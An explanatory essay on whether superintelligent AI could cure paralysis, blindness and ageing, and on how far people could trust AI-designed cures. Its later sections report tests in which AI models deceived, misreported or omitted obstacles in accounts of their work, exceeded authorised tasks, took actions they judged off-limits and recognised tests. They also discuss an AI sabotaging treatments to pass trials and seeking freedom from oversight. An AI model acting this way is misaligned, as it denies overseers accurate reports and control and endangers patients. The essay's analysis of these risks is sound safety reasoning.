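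About one person in five with a complete injury improves by at least one grade on the standard scale without the treatment. At that rate, there is about an 18% chance that two or more of four patients would improve anyway. The man who stood improved by several grades, which is much rarer, so his recovery is more encouraging than the fact that two of the four improved. But only a larger trial with a control group could show that the cells caused it. Even then, doctors would find it hard to tell whether the new cells had joined the patient's nerve circuits or only kept his own cells alive.

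### Cursors, robot arms and voices

AI has contributed most to brain-computer interfaces. A person who can't move her hand can still try to, and the nerve cells in her motor cortex fire in a different pattern for each attempted movement. To train the software, she watches a cursor move and tries to follow it while electrodes record the firing. The software learns which pattern goes with each direction, and can then move the cursor in that direction when it detects the pattern.

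Neuralink's Telepathy implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. Some users have typed up to 40 words a minute, according to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026), which gives no error rate. In Teslarati's *Neuralink expands beyond US with breakthrough brain chip implants in Canada*, a Toronto surgeon says his first patient could move a cursor within minutes. But a few weeks after Neuralink's first operation in 2024, some of the threads slipped out of the patient's brain. Engineers changed the decoding software and he regained control of the cursor, which was possible only because enough electrodes were still working.

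The implant doesn't restore movement, feeling or the person's natural voice, and the surgery carries a risk of bleeding, infection and seizures, as Capital's *Cipuri implantate în creier* notes. More than 30 people had received the implant by November 2026. The FDA has now allowed a pivotal trial for people with ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease. Participants must have a reliable carer and little or no use of their hands, and should expect to take part for about two years, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). The FDA may then need 12 to 18 months for its review. If Neuralink waits for the full two years of results, approval is unlikely before 2030.

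The same signals can move a limb. In 2017 a group in Cleveland connected a paralysed man's motor cortex to electrodes in the muscles of his own arm, and he used it to drink coffee and feed himself while a motorised support held the arm up. Others have controlled robot arms. The brain's signals drift from day to day, so the software gradually loses accuracy. Karunesh Ganguly's group in San Francisco reported in 2025 that a program which allowed for this drift let a paralysed man use a robot arm for seven months with only small adjustments.

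Speech has improved fastest. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of the brain of a man with ALS whose speech few people could understand. When he tried to talk, one program predicted the sounds he was attempting, and a language model converted them into the most likely words. After half an hour of training, the system got 99.6% of words right from a list of 50. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, its accuracy later settled at 97.5%, at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. At that accuracy, a ten-word sentence would be free of mistakes roughly 78% of the time (0.975<sup>10</sup>).

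His words appeared on a screen, and a computer read them out when he had finished the sentence. This delay makes it hard to interrupt or join in a joke. In 2025 two groups removed most of it. Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues at Berkeley and San Francisco produced speech in steps of 80 milliseconds for a woman who had lost her voice to a stroke. She reached about 47 words a minute with a vocabulary of about 1,000. At Davis, Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues turned the brain signals of the man with ALS directly into sound almost instantly, so he could stress a word, ask a question or sing a simple tune. Listeners understood nearly 60% of his words through the system, compared with 4% when he spoke unaided.

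So the more accurate system is accurate partly because of the language model, which fills gaps with what people usually say. A more powerful model would make fewer visible mistakes, but it might also replace an unusual remark with a likely one. The user can correct this if he sees the text in time, but someone who can't move at all may have no quick way to object.

### What greater intelligence could change

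More intelligence would probably help most with decoding brain signals. The signals already exist, computers can test a new program in hours, and a patient can tell at once whether the cursor went where she wanted. These are close to the conditions that made AlphaFold possible. A superintelligence might decode fluent speech from the signals today's electrodes record, or let PRIMA patients recognise faces.

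It could also design finer chips and gentler electrodes, though people would still have to make them and surgeons would have to implant them. Faster surgery has limited benefits. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports that Neuralink's new robot can insert a thread in 1.5 seconds instead of 17, which saves about 16 minutes for 64 threads, but someone still has to open the patient's skull.

Repairing the nerves themselves is harder. Researchers would have to make nerve fibres grow, guide them to the right cells and stop them from growing where they shouldn't. A superintelligent AI might find the right combination of signals, or a safe way to return injured cells in the eye to a younger state. Fish do something similar, so no known law of nature forbids it. But the distances are longer in people, so new fibres would still take months to grow across them, and the person would then need months of training before the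 fibres were useful.

Proving safety would take longer still. Luxturna was already on sale when doctors recognised that the retina could waste away after treatment, and MCO-010 looked better after one year than after two. For some risks, a larger trial can replace a longer one. If 300 people used an implant for a year and no implant failed, doctors could be about 95% sure that the yearly failure rate was below 1%. A trial of 30 people would need ten years without a failure to show the same. This works only if an implant is as likely to fail in its first year as in any other. If scar tissue slowly built up around the electrodes and stopped them working in year eight, a one-year trial would miss the problem however many patients it had.

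## What it would take to end death from ageing

Someone who regains her sight or walks again will still grow old. In rich countries, most people die of diseases that are rare in the young, such as cancer, heart disease and dementia. Curing all of them would not end death, and would add far fewer years than most people expect, because old people who escape one disease soon die of another.

### Gompertz's law

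In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's chance of dying rises by a roughly constant proportion with each year of age. In modern notation, the mortality hazard at age *x* is

*h*(*x*) = *a*e<sup>*bx*</sup>

where *a* sets the overall level of risk and *b* sets how fast it rises. In rich countries the hazard doubles about every eight years, which makes *b* equal to ln 2 ÷ 8, or about 0.087. On that rule, someone with a 0.1% chance of dying at 40 has a 0.2% chance at 48, 3.2% at 80 and 12.8% at 96.

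The law applies only to adults, since small children become less likely to die as they grow. Boys in Japan have a 0.2% chance of dying in their first year but a 0.009% chance at the age of five, according to the 2025 life table from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *令和７(2025)年簡易生命表（男）*. A boy who kept a five-year-old's risk for ever would live another 11,000 years on average.

Curing a disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age multiplies the hazard by 0.75. Because the hazard grows exponentially, this has the same effect as taking some number of years, *s*, off everyone's age:

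0.75 × *a*e<sup>*bx*</sup> = *a*e<sup>*b*(*x* − *s*)</sup>

Solving for *s* gives ln(1 ÷ 0.75) ÷ *b*, or about 3.3 years. After the cure, a 60-year-old would have the risk that a 56.7-year-old had before. The risk would still double every eight years, so the cure would delay death by only about 3.3 years.

| Cut in the risk of death at every adult age | Same as being younger by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 years |
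| 25% | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 8 years |
| 90% | 27 years |
| 99% | 53 years |
| 99.9% | 80 years |

A newborn boy in Japan can expect to live 81 years. To raise that to the 150 years in Amodei's essay this way, medicine would have to remove about 99.7% of the risk of death at every age. Men and women already differ by something similar to the shift in the table. *Male mortality rates mirror mortality rates of older females*, a study of 13 rich countries, found that men die at the rates of somewhat older women.

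Official estimates also show small gains. The Japanese ministry's *特定死因を除去した場合の平均余命の延びの推移* calculates how much longer people would live if a single cause of death disappeared. In 2025, eliminating cancer would have added 3.1 years to life expectancy at birth for men and 2.7 for women. Eliminating heart disease would have added 1.4 and 1.1 years, and eliminating stroke about seven months for each sex. For a man aged 90, eliminating cancer would have added about six months.

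About four in ten Japanese babies will die of one of these three diseases, according to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Under Gompertz's law, removing 40% of deaths at every age would add 5.9 years to life expectancy. The ministry's estimates for removing each disease separately add up to 5.1 years for men and 4.3 for women, although removing all three together would add somewhat more than the sum. The ministry's figures differ from the Gompertz figure partly because cancer causes a smaller share of deaths among the very old. A girl born in Japan in 2025 is most likely to die of "old age", which Japanese doctors record as a cause in its own right.

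Treatments that lower *b* would achieve much more. If someone's risk of dying doubled every 16 years from the age of 40, instead of every eight, she would reach the risk of today's 88-year-olds at 136. If her risk stopped rising at 40 and stayed at 0.1% a year, she would live another 1,000 years on average. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years comes from the same reasoning, with a slightly lower risk.

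The benefit depends heavily on the age at which the risk of death stops rising. A treatment that froze an 80-year-old woman's annual risk of death at 3.2% would give her about 31 more years on average. People who are already old would need rejuvenation to live for centuries, because halting the rise would leave them at their current risk.

### Whether life expectancy is reaching a limit

Amodei calls another doubling of life expectancy "on trend". Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, thinks that trend is over. In 2024 he and his colleagues studied the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by only six and a half years on average since 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*.

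Under Gompertz's law, adding 6.5 years means cutting death rates by about 43% at every age, so even this modest gain took a lot of medical progress. Earlier generations gained years more easily, by saving children who then lived for decades. Japan has little left to gain this way. Its life table for men implies that preventing every death before age five would add less than three months to life expectancy.

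In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky compares treating the diseases of old age to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which the moles come up faster the longer people live. He predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was very unlikely to pass 85. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), Harvard biologist William Mair points out that the longest human lifespan has not changed while the average has risen. Nobody is known to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

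A separate study, by José Andrade and colleagues, compared life expectancy by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Andrade says in the Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* that people born in 1980 could have expected to live to 100 if the trend of the early 20th century had continued. Each year's newborns used to live about 0.46 years longer than the previous year's. ADA News' *Life expectancy gains may be slowing for current generations* reports that six forecasting methods put the gain 37% to 52% lower for people born between 1939 and 2000. These figures are forecasts, since most of those people are still alive.

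Other demographers are more hopeful. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) accepts that gains have slowed but notes that northern Italy, Switzerland and parts of Spain are still making them. In the 1960s, many experts thought progress was nearly finished because medicine had already defeated most infectious diseases, but deaths from heart disease and stroke then fell sharply. Several earlier estimates of the maximum human lifespan have also proved too low.

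Both sides are mostly arguing about what ordinary medicine will do, but their figures still matter for Amodei's forecast. At the pace since 1990, a century of progress would add about 22 years to life expectancy. If that progress happened in a decade, a Japanese man's life expectancy would rise from 81 to about 104, well short of 150. Researchers would have to slow ageing itself to get further, and Olshansky thinks they might be able to. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more money for research into the biology of ageing.

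One claim is that the body itself limits how long people can live. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a 2022 review, describes a report that even in ideal conditions, blood markers of ageing would go out of control somewhere between the ages of 120 and 150. That report extrapolates from people who have had no treatment for ageing. It may show when an unrepaired body would fail, but it can't rule out that repairing the body would let people live longer.

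### Slowing ageing in animals

Biologists can already make some animals live much longer. Silencing one gene in a worm can nearly double its lifespan, as *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts. Gains in ordinary laboratory mice are smaller. The best-tested drug is rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to prevent organ rejection. In 2009 three American laboratories fed it to mice aged 600 days, roughly equivalent to 60 in a person. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. In a later experiment, a higher dose started at nine months raised median lifespan by 26% in females and 23% in males.

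Other treatments have similar effects. In 2024, researchers in Singapore and London reported that an antibody against an inflammatory protein called IL-11 lengthened median lifespan by 25% in female mice and 22.5% in males. The diabetes drug acarbose lengthened it by 22% in males but only 5% in females. In 2025, a German group combined rapamycin with a cancer drug, trametinib, and lengthened lifespan by about 30%.

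A gain of 25% would take human life expectancy from 80 to 100, but people may well gain less. Many laboratory mice die of cancer, and rapamycin slows tumours, so some of the mice's extra life could come from delaying that one disease. Laboratory mice also live in clean cages, while people taking a drug that weakened their immune system would be exposed to infections every winter.

Human trials have so far measured much narrower outcomes than lifespan. In one American trial, 114 people completed 48 weeks on either low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo. The main outcome was the amount of fat around their organs, which the drug did not significantly reduce. Women on the higher dose gained some muscle and reported less pain.

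### Making old cells younger

Drugs like rapamycin seem to slow decline, while cellular reprogramming aims to reverse it. As a cell ages, the chemical marks that control which of its genes are active change. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that switching on four genes could return an adult mouse cell to a state like an embryonic stem cell's. This process also resets many of the marks.

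Full reprogramming would be disastrous inside the body. A heart cell that became a stem cell would stop beating, and mice in which researchers kept the genes switched on have developed tumours. Partial reprogramming therefore switches the genes on only for a while, in the hope that the cell will recover some youthful features and keep its identity. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators left out c-Myc, the one of the four genes most closely linked to cancer, and used the other three in mice with damaged optic nerves. Nerve cells regrew, and the treatment reversed vision loss in old mice and in mice with glaucoma (Ledford, 2026, *World-first*).

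Rejuvenate Bio, an American company, gave the same three genes to male mice that were 124 weeks old. It reported that their median remaining life was 109% longer than that of untreated mice, at 18.5 weeks instead of 8.9. Total lifespan rose by only about 7%. That is still impressive for a treatment that began so late, but it does not come close to showing that the mice had become young.

AI has already contributed to this field. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company that Altman has funded, said that a specialised model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised stem cell markers more than 50-fold. This could make reprogramming far more efficient. But the markers show how close a cell is to becoming a stem cell, and a treatment for living people has to stop the reprogramming well before that point.

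The cancer risk grows with the number of treated cells. If one treated cell in a billion started a tumour, treating the million or so cells whose fibres form an optic nerve would cause a tumour in about one patient in 1,000. At the same rate, treating a trillion cells throughout the body would cause an average of 1,000 tumours per patient. The rate is invented, but whole-body rejuvenation would need a far safer method than an eye treatment. A. M. Shorrocks, a cancer cell biologist and co-author of *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, doubts that anyone could strike the right balance in all of an adult's cells.

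### The first trial in people

The first human trial of partial reprogramming targets the eye, where a tumour or other serious side effect is less likely to kill. It tests ER-100, a treatment from the Boston company Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded. In April 2026 an ophthalmologist in California injected it into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026).

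A harmless virus carries the three genes into the retinal ganglion cells. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can turn them off by stopping the drug. Patients in this trial take it for eight weeks.

On 8 October, Life Biosciences (2026) reported on the first three patients after 56 days. None had a serious adverse event. Two did better on a test in which patients press a button when they see a spot of light. At 28% or more of the points tested, each of these two could see a light less than half as bright as before (an improvement of more than four decibels). The safety board agreed to triple the dose for the next patients.

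Results on this test vary from day to day, especially in eyes with glaucoma, and people often improve with practice. The trial has no control group. James Tsai, a New York glaucoma specialist not involved in the trial, called the news exciting but very early, according to Newsbeast's *Εμμονή με την αιώνια νεότητα για τους δισεκατομμυριούχους της Σίλικον Βάλεϊ*. He suggested the treatment might have improved the signals from surviving cells without regrowing tissue. Eight weeks is also far too short to look for cancer.

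By late November the trial had moved to higher doses, and the company expects to complete its main measurements in May 2027, according to The News International's *FDA clears first age-reversal gene therapy trial for vision loss*. The company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, and later some with a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve.

Pete Williams, an eye researcher in Melbourne, told Ledford that even a clear success would not settle whether the treated cells were truly younger, or whether reprogramming could lengthen life. Matt Kaeberlein, who runs a longevity company, sees a big potential benefit but also a high potential for "catastrophic side effects". Life Biosciences says it isn't attempting whole-body rejuvenation yet.

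### How long proof would take

A treatment that people start in middle age could take half a century to prove, because researchers would have to wait for most of the participants to die. Trials in monkeys also take decades. In the late 1980s, two American groups began feeding rhesus monkeys about 30% fewer calories to see whether they would live longer. More than 20 years later, one group reported that they did and the other reported that they didn't, possibly because the groups used different diets and started the monkeys on them at different ages.

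A trial could detect the effect of a very strong treatment faster in old people than in younger ones. Suppose a trial treats half of 10,000 people aged 72, and the treatment stops their yearly risk of death from rising above 1.6%. After eight years, about 840 of the untreated people would have died, compared with 600 of the treated ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. If the participants were 40 instead, about 58 untreated and 40 treated people would have died, and chance could explain the gap. A superintelligence that invented a powerful rejuvenation treatment could therefore prove within a decade that the treatment saved old people's lives, but not that it would keep working for centuries.

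Weaker treatments are more likely to come first, and researchers have looked for outcomes that take less time to measure. Nir Barzilai and colleagues designed a six-year trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. It would count new cases of heart disease, cancer and dementia together with deaths. Because these events are more common than deaths alone, the trial could be smaller or shorter. But a drug might delay a first heart attack without changing how long people live.

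### Ageing clocks

The fastest surrogate endpoint would be an ageing clock, a program that estimates a person's biological age from a blood sample. Its designers take measurements from thousands of people, often of chemical marks on DNA or of proteins, and use a computer to find which patterns correlate with age or early death.

Some ageing clocks predict who will die sooner, but to be a good trial endpoint, a clock must also predict the effect of a treatment. A treatment could improve a clock's reading without extending life, just as dyeing grey hair hides a sign of age.

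Clocks can also give conflicting results. In a trial called CALERIE, healthy adults cut their calories by about 12% for two years. One clock, which estimates the pace of ageing, showed it slowing by 2% to 3%. Two others, which estimate biological age, showed no change. Nobody knows which was right, because most participants were too young for the trial to show an effect on deaths.

Rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, is a more recent case. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six clocks based on blood proteins showed a younger biological age in the drug's trial. Garth cautions that slower ageing is hard to separate from the effect of treating the disease. Lung scarring changes many proteins in the blood, so a drug that reduced the scarring could lower patients' measured age while the rest of their bodies aged as before. A trial in healthy old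 people would be more informative.

As of late 2026, no clock is known to have reliably predicted which treatments make people live longer. To show that one can, researchers would need blood samples taken before and after several treatments with known effects on survival. They could save time by testing stored blood from finished trials, such as those of blood pressure drugs. AI could quickly use data from those samples to find better clocks. But a clock that worked for blood pressure drugs might fail for reprogramming, which directly changes the chemical marks that many clocks measure.

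### What physics allows

People who expect superintelligence to end ageing often argue that no law of physics forbids it. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder increases in an isolated system, but a body isn't isolated. It takes in food and gives off heat and waste, so in principle it can keep repairing itself for as long as it has energy. Some simple animals, such as the freshwater polyp *Hydra*, show little or no rise in their death rate with age. Every human egg also belongs to an unbroken line of living cells going back billions of years.

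This argument refutes the claim that ageing is inevitable for every living thing, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the necessary repairs or carry them out safely in a person. *Hydra* constantly replaces its cells, but doing the same in a human brain would risk destroying the connections that hold memories. The line of egg cells survives partly because defective eggs and embryos die, a process that can't keep an individual person alive. People who lived past 122 might also develop kinds of damage that no doctor has ever seen.

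In *Escape Velocity*, the biologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) discussed a radio debate in which Sinclair suggested that medicine could extend human life only modestly, by perhaps 30%. De Grey sided with Sinclair's opponent, the bioethicist Leon Kass, who thought a modest success could lead to much larger ones. This is the idea behind "escape velocity" in Amodei's essay, in which early treatments keep people alive until better ones arrive.

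Under Gompertz's law, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by 8.3% a year to stop a person's risk of dying from rising as she gets older. The gains Olshansky measured correspond to about 1.9% a year. Amodei's tenfold acceleration would be more than enough if death rates also fell ten times as fast, but in the past new drugs have not kept pace with better tools. The improvement would also have to continue for as long as people wanted to live. If it stopped for 16 years, everyone's risk of dying would quadruple.

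## Whether people could trust a cure they do not understand

A superintelligence might design a treatment that no biologist could understand. Patients could still have good reason to take it, because doctors can find out whether a treatment works without knowing why it works, who designed it or how. In a randomised trial, chance alone decides who gets the treatment. If the trial is large enough, the treated and untreated groups will be similar in age, genes, diet and everything else, including things nobody has thought to measure. If the treated group then does much better, the treatment is almost certainly the reason.

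Doctors already use drugs they do not fully understand. Chemists first made paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) in 1878, and doctors have used it since 1887. Yet *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* notes that the drug's American package insert says its precise mechanism "is not established". Researchers once proposed that it worked through an enzyme called COX-3, but the review *Paracetamol* reports that later studies largely failed to confirm that this matters in people.

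Lithium is a similar case. Psychiatrists have used it for about 75 years, chiefly for bipolar disorder. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reviews its effects on cell membranes, the immune system, daily rhythms and much else, and concludes that nobody has fully worked out how it helps. It may act in many ways at once. Bipolar disorder may also be several illnesses that lithium treats differently, as *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* suggests.

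A treatment can do harm even when the theory behind it is convincing. Researchers had good reasons to think that beta-carotene and vitamin A would protect smokers from lung cancer. But in a large American trial, the people who took them had more lung cancer and more deaths than those on a placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

Some philosophers therefore argue that accuracy matters more than explanation. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote describes their case as a consistency argument that people should judge opaque AI by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. The debate is mostly about programs that diagnose patients, but the argument applies at least as well to drugs.

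However, doctors trust paracetamol and lithium partly because millions of people have taken them for decades, so their main harms are well known. A new cure would have been tested only in trials, which are much better at showing benefits than at ruling out harms.

### What a clean trial leaves open

Suppose *n* patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If each patient's true risk is *π*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *π*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually ask how high the risk could be before a clean result would happen only one time in 20. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact answer:

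(1 − *π*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *π* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three", for groups of more than 30, to surgeons who were reporting no complications from new keyhole operations.

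If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a billion people then took the drug, up to a million of them could suffer that harm.

A million is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can mislead people who use them in further calculations. Someone who thought every possible risk equally likely before the trial would expect about 333,000 cases after it found none (a billion ÷ 3,002). If similar drugs had hardly ever caused the harm, a sensible estimate would be far lower.

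The limit can also be much higher for some patients than for others. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule to subgroups too, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 150 of the 3,000 patients were over 80, their risk could be as high as 2%.

The rule works only if doctors would recognise a single case, but many harms look like ordinary illness. Suppose 1% of people have a heart attack each year and a drug raises this to 1.1%, which is again one extra case per 1,000. In a one-year trial with 3,000 people in each group, about 33 people on the drug and 30 in the other group would have heart attacks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 160,000 people in each group.

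A larger trial won't reveal harms that appear after it ends, and harms to descendants can take decades to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, doctors in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed the mothers and their babies for five years would have missed the cancer. A harm that first appeared in grandchildren could take half a century to discover.

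Another difficulty with changes in mood or judgement is that researchers have to think of measuring them. If they did, a trial with about 1,600 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift so small that the average treated person scored above 54% of untreated people, instead of 50%. But doctors treated Parkinson's disease with drugs that imitate dopamine for years before they recognised that some patients became compulsive gamblers. A treatment that made people slightly more trusting would be harder still to catch, because those people might well tell the researchers that they were satisfied. A shift that hardly matters in one person could matter a great deal if a billion voters had the treatment.

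### Mistakes, money and hidden aims

Some of these harms could come from an honest mistake. In the 1990s, researchers trained a neural network on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often in the records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, but a doctor who used the prediction to send them home would have put them in danger. Trials are good at catching mistakes with common, quick effects. If a drug caused an obvious harm in one patient in 100, the chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 patients would be less than one in a trillion.

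People might also distrust a cure because its maker wants to sell it. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Merck's painkiller Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older drug, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. This was possible, but Merck also had a financial interest in that explanation. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found that people taking the drug had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as people taking a placebo.

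Medicine has defences against this. Companies must register many trials in advance, regulators can inspect the data, and other scientists can repeat the work. They rely on the fact that a company may present a trial too favourably but usually can't control what its drug does in patients' bodies.

Ordinary drug trials assume that a treatment acts the same way during the trial as after it. A molecule that damages the liver will damage it inside the trial as often as outside, so the first 3,000 patients are a fair guide to later ones. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* that nature may be hard to understand, but it doesn't change its tactics to defeat the scientist, as a human opponent would. A superintelligent AI with aims of its own might be able to design a treatment whose harms appeared only after the trial.

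Test results can be misleading when a designer builds a product to pass the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. A laboratory that repeated the official test would have got the same clean result. Researchers found the problem by measuring the exhaust on the road.

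A designer who knew how long a trial would last might choose a treatment that did its harm afterwards. The rule of three would then be useless, because it assumes that the trial lasts long enough for the harm to appear. Suppose people think there is a 1% chance that an AI has sabotaged a treatment in this way. If honest treatments pass their trials nine times in ten and sabotaged ones always pass, a successful trial raises the chance of sabotage slightly, to 1.1%, however large the trial.

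Sabotage of this kind would be hard to carry out. The AI would have to predict a treatment's effects on people years later without having tried it, and sceptics such as Javorsky doubt that any intelligence could do this without far better data. The AI might also have no motive, since an AI that wanted more freedom could probably gain more by providing cures that worked. But if the AI also ran the trial, kept the records and wrote the report, it could mislead people by leaving something out, which would take no unusual knowledge of biology.

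### How honest present models are

Current models sometimes leave things out. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking with them first.

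The model was better at completing complex tasks, though, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. This would be a problem in medicine too, because people would want an AI looking for a cure to be persistent.

OpenAI deserves credit for running the tests and giving up a planned release because of them. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's document on an earlier model, describes an alignment evaluation that could stop the company from using the model even internally. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers tests of whether the model deceives users, and evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, both outside bodies.

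In the institute's simulated cyber-security tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted limits and then took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have suspected that the situation was not real.

The evidence from models released since then is mixed. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within its limits and to be honest about what it couldn't do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By then, after a pause, it had resumed training its most capable models with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping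 Prior Release* (2026).

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also found that it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

These findings don't show that any model has a secret long-term plan. The models were mostly doing computer tasks, and they may leave out obstacles because their training rewarded them for appearing to finish the job. But if a model left a failed batch or a missing patient out of a trial report, the people who later took the drug would face the same risk whatever the reason.

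Signs that models can detect tests are a more general problem, and the one Häggström warned about. A model might behave well only during tests, like the Volkswagens that cut their emissions only when tested. Safety researchers therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same way after testing, whereas doctors can assume this about an ordinary drug.

### The offer of a cure

A cure could work and still be dangerous because of what people gave up to get it. An AI might have designed nine good treatments while scientists checked every experiment. Its maker might then say it could cure cancer a year sooner if it ran its own laboratory and nobody reviewed its orders. More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, according to Transformer, so a health minister who insisted on the review would have to explain to families a delay that seemed to cause almost ten million deaths.

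The nine successes would be weaker evidence than they seemed. Nine successes in nine attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 28%. The AI was also supervised each time, so the successes are little evidence of what it would do unsupervised. But people who had seen nine diseases cured would probably be grateful, and might feel that further checks were insulting or cruel.

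People might accept a cure they do not understand without being tricked into it. Javorsky already accuses companies of using the hope of a cure to justify a race, and governments might loosen controls for fear that a rival country would get the cure first. Patients and their families can also press regulators hard. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after patient groups had campaigned for it, even though no member of the agency's advisory panel had voted that the main trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked. The maker discontinued the drug in 2024.

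Such pressure can be justified. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists pushed the FDA to give dying patients earlier access to experimental drugs, and they were largely right. But those patients were risking their own bodies, whereas giving an AI more freedom could put everyone at risk and might be impossible to reverse.

Some patients would resist the offer. Pierson, for one, would wait even at the cost of her fertility.

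Governments could reduce the pressure by deciding how much freedom an AI's record justifies before anyone knows which cure is at stake. They could also ask for the treatment without giving the AI more freedom. If it already knows how to make a drug, it can give people the recipe, and they can make and test the drug themselves. This is harder if the AI still needs to do experiments, but people could run them for it, more slowly. Governments should therefore judge a request for less supervision separately, however valuable the cure.

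### How sceptical regulators should be

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asks regulators to prepare for much better drugs. He argues that the FDA and its European counterpart take seven to eight years over a typical drug partly because they make "pessimistic assumptions", expecting most candidates to fail and many of those that work to have serious safety problems. He says he doesn't want "snake-oil drugs", but that if AI soon produces many treatments that work extremely well, regulators should take them seriously and avoid "excessive skepticism".

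Some of his reasoning is sound, because passing the same trial is stronger evidence that a drug works when more of the candidates are useful. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter trials that pass 90% of useful drugs and 5% of useless ones. If 100 of the drugs are useful, 90 useful and 45 useless drugs pass, so a drug that passes has a 67% chance of working. If 500 are useful, the chance rises to 95%. But regulators would need evidence that the candidates had improved, which only the results of earlier trials could provide. The calculation also does not account for harms that appear late.

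Amodei suggests that regulators set standards now for accepting AI in place of some slow or expensive steps in drug development. An AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, reducing the need to test it in several animal species. It might also choose the dose or help develop surrogate endpoints. He also mentions synthetic control arms, which let researchers recruit fewer untreated patients by comparing treated patients with a group built from existing data.

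That last idea could weaken the best reason for trusting a treatment nobody understands, because if chance no longer decides who gets the treatment, the patients who get it may differ from those who don't in ways nobody measured. Using AI to predict a drug's toxicity raises a similar problem if the same system designed the drug, because one mistake could affect both the drug and the safety check.

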